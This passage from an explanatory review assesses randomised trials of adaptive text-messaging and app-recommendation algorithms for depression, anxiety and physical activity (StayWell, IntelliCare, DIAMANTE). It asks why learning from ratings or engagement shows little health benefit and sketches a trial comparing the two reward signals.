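Across all three groups, depression scores fell by 25% and anxiety scores by 24%. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, although anxiety came close (*p* = 0.053). The adaptive group had the largest falls on both scales, but it also started with the highest scores, and all three groups finished at almost the same level. People with higher starting scores tend to improve more. Those who started at 10 or above on the PHQ-8 improved by 4.45 points, compared with 0.47 points for those who started below 10. The adaptive group's higher starting scores therefore probably explain some of its larger falls.

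The trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The adaptive group's depression scores fell by 0.64 points more than the random group's, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 1.4. A trial of this size would reliably detect a difference of about 1.1 points.

It also doesn't show whether StayWell as a whole helped anyone. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that answering a daily mood question may itself be a treatment, since tracking mood is a common part of therapy. But every group answered the question, so there is no group without it for comparison, and the fall of 2.8 points is close to what the trout lesson produced.

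#### Problems in the adaptive group

The team removed 97 people in the adaptive group from the trial because a coding error had stopped them getting the algorithm's messages as intended. Removing people after randomisation can make groups less comparable. With those 97 included, the adaptive group would have had 475 people, about 100 more than either of the other groups, although the software was meant to fill all three equally. The paper does not explain the imbalance. If the team recruited replacements, the replacements joined later than most other participants, which might also help to explain the group's higher starting scores.

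*A Text Messaging Intervention (StayWell at Home) to Counteract Depression and Anxiety* (2021) reports that a coding error in an earlier StayWell trial sent random messages to everyone, so the team could not test the learning algorithm at all.

Even when the software worked in the later trial, the algorithm's choices looked much like random ones. People in the adaptive group received each message category between 8.0 and 8.4 times on average, compared with 8.1 to 8.5 times in the random group. Nobody in either group received any category more than 18 times in 60 days, so the algorithm never strongly favoured one category for anyone. It may have learned which days or times suited each category, which these totals would not show. If it did not, the trial compared random messages with nearly random ones, and its result is little guide to what an algorithm with stronger preferences could do.

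#### The result in milder cases

Among the 403 people who started with a PHQ-8 score below 10, depression fell by 1.18 points more in the adaptive group than in the random group (*p* = 0.028). This result is a reason to run another trial, but it is weak evidence of a benefit. The researchers tested subgroups only after the main comparison showed no difference, and they tested four, splitting participants into milder and more severe cases of depression and of anxiety. If the algorithm had no effect, four independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time. The paper's discussion describes the adaptive group as improving more than both other groups, but the only significant difference the paper reports is with the random group.

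### IntelliCare and app use

IntelliCare has 12 apps, linked by a Hub app, and each is built around one technique, such as relaxation or challenging unhelpful thoughts. Mohr, Schueller and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of the Effects of Coaching and Receipt of App Recommendations*, gave the apps to 301 US adults for eight weeks and followed them for another six months. About half got a coach, who phoned once and then texted two or three times a week. Separately, about half got a weekly recommendation to try a new app. The recommendation software was trained on the records of about 100,000 earlier users to predict which apps a person was likely to use, given what they had used so far.

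| | Median sessions in eight weeks | PHQ-9, start | PHQ-9, week 8 | PHQ-9, six months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 232 | 13.0 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| No recommendations | 202 | 13.4 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Coach | 215 | 13.0 | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| No coach | 218 | 13.5 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Recommendations increased use by a statistically significant 30 sessions. Mohr and colleagues conclude that recommendations also improved depression, because scores followed significantly different paths over time in the two groups (*p* = 0.04). But unadjusted scores fell by almost the same amount in eight weeks (5.5 points with recommendations and 5.3 without), and after six months the group without recommendations had improved slightly more. Recommendations had no significant effect on anxiety.

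Coaching had nearly the opposite pattern. People with coaches tried a median of 11 apps, compared with 7 for people without coaches, but didn't have more sessions. Their anxiety improved significantly more, and their depression probably did too (*p* = 0.06). An algorithm rewarded for sessions would not have learned to favour coaching, even though coaching seems to have helped more than the recommendations did.

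In the trial, each additional session was associated with a final PHQ-9 score about 0.01 points lower. Even if the sessions caused all of that difference, 30 more would lower the score by only about 0.3 points.

Because the comparison group got no recommendations, the trial can't show whether learned recommendations are better than random ones. In an earlier field trial, described in *IntelliCare* (Mohr, Tomasino and colleagues, 2017), the Hub recommended apps at random. Participants opened the apps three to four times a day, similar to the 3.9 times a day in the later trial. This is only weak evidence that learning added little, because the two trials enrolled different people.

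#### Recommendations in the public release

IntelliCare was also free for anyone to download. *Evaluation of a recommender app for apps for the treatment of depression* (Cheung, Ling and colleagues, 2018) compared 2,311 people who started with the Hub with 5,746 who never used it. After 16 weeks, 21% of Hub users were still using an IntelliCare app, compared with 11% of the others. Hub users averaged 4 to 10 sessions a week, while the others averaged 2 to 4.

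People decided for themselves whether to install the Hub, and those who did may have been more committed. The Hub also gathered notifications from all the apps in one place, which could have increased use without any recommendations. A comparison among Hub users avoids some of these problems. For all 12 apps, people used an app more in the week after the Hub recommended it than in the week after the Hub recommended a different one. So recommendations probably get people to try apps, but the study did not measure symptoms.

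### DIAMANTE and daily steps

DIAMANTE learned from behaviour recorded by phones. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of patients from public clinics in San Francisco and people who answered online advertisements. For 24 weeks, one group received a weekly question about mood. A second group also received random daily texts, some reporting recent steps ("Yesterday, you walked 3824 steps") and some encouraging people to walk more. For a third group, Thompson sampling chose the type of text and the time of day most likely to increase the next day's steps.

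The adaptive group's daily steps rose by an estimated 606, or 19%, over the 24 weeks. They rose by 59 in the random group and 136 in the group with only the mood question. The adaptive group's faster increase was statistically significant. At an ordinary pace, 606 steps is about six minutes of walking.

This is the most encouraging result in the table, because the trial had a random comparison and didn't depend on people's opinions. But the adaptive group again started behind, and it finished only about 50 steps a day ahead. In the fitted trends, it rose from about 3,200 steps a day to 3,800, while the random group rose from 3,700 to 3,760. The trial ran through the pandemic, so if the adaptive group happened to include more people who were temporarily inactive at the start, its step count could have recovered without the algorithm's help.

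The statistical model also makes the result look more certain than it is. It allowed each person a different starting level but assumed that everyone in a group followed the same trend. One person may take up walking while another injures a knee, and with about 55 people in each group, a few such changes could shift the average considerably. The team had planned for 276 participants but analysed 168, after excluding 27 people who had not installed the app properly or had too little usable step data. Among people recruited online, the adaptive group's trend was not significantly better than the others.

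Unlike StayWell's algorithm, DIAMANTE's clearly changed what people received. It sent texts about the benefits of walking on 37% of days, compared with 25% under random selection. It sent no encouragement on 9% of days, compared with 24%, and no report of steps on 6%, compared with 20%. The adaptive group therefore got more texts, which alone might have increased walking. A fourth group that received random texts every day would have separated the effect of better-chosen texts from the effect of more texts.

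The trial measured depression at the start and sent a follow-up survey at 24 weeks, but the paper reports no change in depression or blood sugar. Walking more is good for people with diabetes, so steps are a better proxy for health than app opens. However, the trial doesn't show that the increase in steps was enough to improve either condition.

### Small Steps and engagement

The Small Steps pilot should test more directly whether engagement improves health. Its registration, Northwestern University's *Adaptive Messaging to Support Depression Self-Management*, predicts that adaptive messages will reduce depression more than random ones because they produce greater engagement. The researchers planned to measure engagement from usage records and participants' own reports, and to track depression for six months after the messages stopped. If the adaptive group engaged more but was no less depressed,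 that would be evidence against using engagement as a reward.

Northwestern University does not appear to have published results yet. The pilot mainly tests procedures for a larger trial, so even if it clearly found no difference, the question would remain open. The adaptive version also uses message ratings, so it will be hard to interpret as a test of engagement signals alone.

### When people follow advice and feel no better

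People can follow advice without any lasting effect on their wellbeing. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their wellbeing*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked 2,302 UK adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of the first group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group.

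Straight after the conversation, wellbeing was slightly lower among people who had discussed a problem than among those who had discussed hobbies. A system rewarded for immediate wellbeing would therefore have favoured conversations about hobbies, and one rewarded when people followed its advice would have favoured conversations about problems, although wellbeing did not differ between the two groups at follow-up.

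People who said they had followed the advice rated it about a point higher on a 5-point scale for making them feel better than those who did not, and their wellbeing improved more. But people who followed advice about hobbies reported just as much benefit, and their wellbeing improved at least as much, so the gains may not be due to the content of the advice. Doing almost anything new may help a little, or people who were already feeling better may have been more willing to try things.

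The trial also tested personalisation by giving the chatbot some participants' background details and survey answers. This raised the share who followed its advice from 74% to 78%. At follow-up, these participants' wellbeing was slightly better than that of people who got unpersonalised advice, but no better than that of the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with months of memory might have a larger effect. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

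In a longer experiment reported by Fortune (2026), half of the 12,365 French adults taking part had regular personal conversations with AI chatbots over 28 days. These participants thought the conversations went well, but the chats may have left them lonelier.

### Why the benefit of learning may not show

For a learning algorithm to improve health, it has to change what people are offered, the new offers have to raise the reward, and a higher reward has to mean better health. As a rough approximation,

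health gain = share of offers changed × gain in reward per changed offer × health gain per unit of reward.

Suppose learning improves half of all offers, each improved offer raises mood by 0.1 points, and each extra point of average mood lowers the PHQ-8 score by 3 points. The average PHQ-8 score would then fall by 0.5 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.15 points. If scores varied as much as StayWell's, a trial would need about 16,000 people in each group to detect this difference reliably. A trial of a thousand people could therefore find no benefit even if the algorithm worked as intended.

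#### Too little data about each person

StayWell's algorithm chose one of seven message options (including no message) and one of three times of day, giving 21 combinations. A person who answered 74% of the mood questions, the average in the adaptive group, gave 44 ratings in 60 days, or about two for each combination. The linear model could share some information between combinations, but it did not learn from other people's data.

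Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest pooling data across users or running the programme for longer. The small RELAX trial found no difference in stress between individual and pooled learning, but it could have detected only a large difference.

#### Options with similar effects

If all the exercises help equally, choosing among them at random works as well as choosing carefully. The six kinds of StayWell tip came from related therapies, and each tip was only a sentence or two long. Figueroa and colleagues estimated that the best kind raised mood by 0.053 points on a 9-point scale. The average gain over all seven options was about 0.024 points. Based on these estimates, an algorithm that sent everyone the best kind of tip every day would raise mood by only about 0.03 points more than random messages would.

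Tailoring could achieve more than this if different people need different tips. Figueroa and colleagues found that morning messages about building skills or handling relationships improved mood more among people in poor or fair health than among people in good health. They tested many combinations of message, person and time, so these patterns need confirming in new data.

StayWell's tips may seem equally good only because none of them did much. The group that got no tips improved about as much as the groups that got them. An earlier analysis, *The effect of cognitive behavioral therapy text messages on mood* (2024), covered 303 people in one StayWell trial and 266 in another, and also found no significant difference in mood between types of message. A better algorithm for choosing among these tips can't do much, so the designers would do better to replace some of them with longer or more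 demanding exercises.

#### A noisy reward

Even a real difference between tips takes time to detect when the reward also varies for other reasons. If one person's mood ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, distinguishing two tips whose effects differ by 0.05 points would take about 6,300 ratings for each tip, or more than 30 years of daily ratings. A difference of half a point would take 63 ratings for each tip, or about four months.

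Mood also rose for the first two weeks of StayWell and then levelled off, whichever messages people received. An algorithm that didn't allow for this could wrongly attribute the rise to the messages it sent in the second week. StayWell's algorithm took recent average mood into account, which should have corrected for most of this trend.

#### Benefits the reward doesn't register

Some advice may help users without increasing the reward. A tip about setting boundaries could lead to an awkward conversation that afternoon and an easier relationship a month later. StayWell collects its mood rating three hours after the tip, so the rating would reflect the awkward conversation but not the later benefit. The stress bandit that Tong and colleagues tested showed the opposite pattern, with immediate relief but no significant improvement over four weeks.

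People also have to act on a suggestion for it to help. *Digital Phenotyping Data to Predict Symptom Improvement and Mental Health App Personalization* (Currey and Torous, 2023) tested activity suggestions based on data from students' phones. Students got suggestions by email, from a chatbot, or not at all. Depression and anxiety changed by similar amounts in all three groups. Of the 41 students who got suggestions, 17 never completed one, so even excellent suggestions could not have helped them. The analysis also included only 67 students, too few to detect a modest benefit.

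### A trial of ratings against engagement

None of these trials randomly assigned people to versions of a health app that differed only in whether the app learned from ratings or from engagement. The closest is Zhao and colleagues' experiment with film recommendations, which measured activity and satisfaction. Researchers could use the stress app to run a health trial of this kind in two stages.

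In the first stage, the app would offer everyone randomly chosen exercises for several weeks, ask for a helpfulness rating after each one, and record whether the user came back the next day. Researchers would use these records to write two sets of rules for choosing exercises, one to maximise ratings and one to maximise next-day returns. Because both sets would come from the same offers to the same people, neither could gain an advantage from chance differences in the early data. Fixing the rules before the second stage would also avoid the problem that Zhang and colleagues found in pooled bandits, where a few early results can change what everyone receives.

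The researchers should then check how often the two sets of rules choose different exercises. If they choose the same exercise on two days out of three, any difference in health will probably be about a third as large as if they always chose different ones, and the trial would need nine times as many people to detect it. Adding more varied exercises first might be better.

In the second stage, the app would randomly assign new users to the rating-based rules, the engagement-based rules or random offers. Everyone would get the same number of prompts, because in DIAMANTE it was hard to separate the effect of better messages from the effect of more messages. The app would also ask everyone for ratings and record everyone's use, so that the groups differed only in how the app chose exercises.

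The main outcome should be a health measure that neither set of rules tries to maximise, such as PHQ-9 score after eight weeks and after six months. The researchers should collect it by email or phone from everyone, including people who have deleted the app. If they asked only current users, the engagement-based version could look worse simply because it had kept more of the people who weren't improving. They could pay people for completing these surveys, but not for rating exercises or opening the app, because that would distort the signals being tested.

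If scores varied as much as in StayWell, detecting a 1-point difference between two groups would take about 360 completed surveys in each. Detecting a half-point difference would take about 1,450 per group, which would require about 1,700 people per group if 85% completed the survey. The three groups would then need about 5,100 people in total, which is feasible for a popular app but more than in any trial in the table.

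Before comparing health outcomes, the researchers should confirm that the rating-based version earned higher ratings and the engagement-based version brought more people back. If either version failed to increase its own reward, the trial could not show whether that reward was a good one to learn from. The trial would also not show how well an app performs while it is still learning. To test that, researchers could run several copies of each learning algorithm, each with its own users, and check whether the copies reach similar results.
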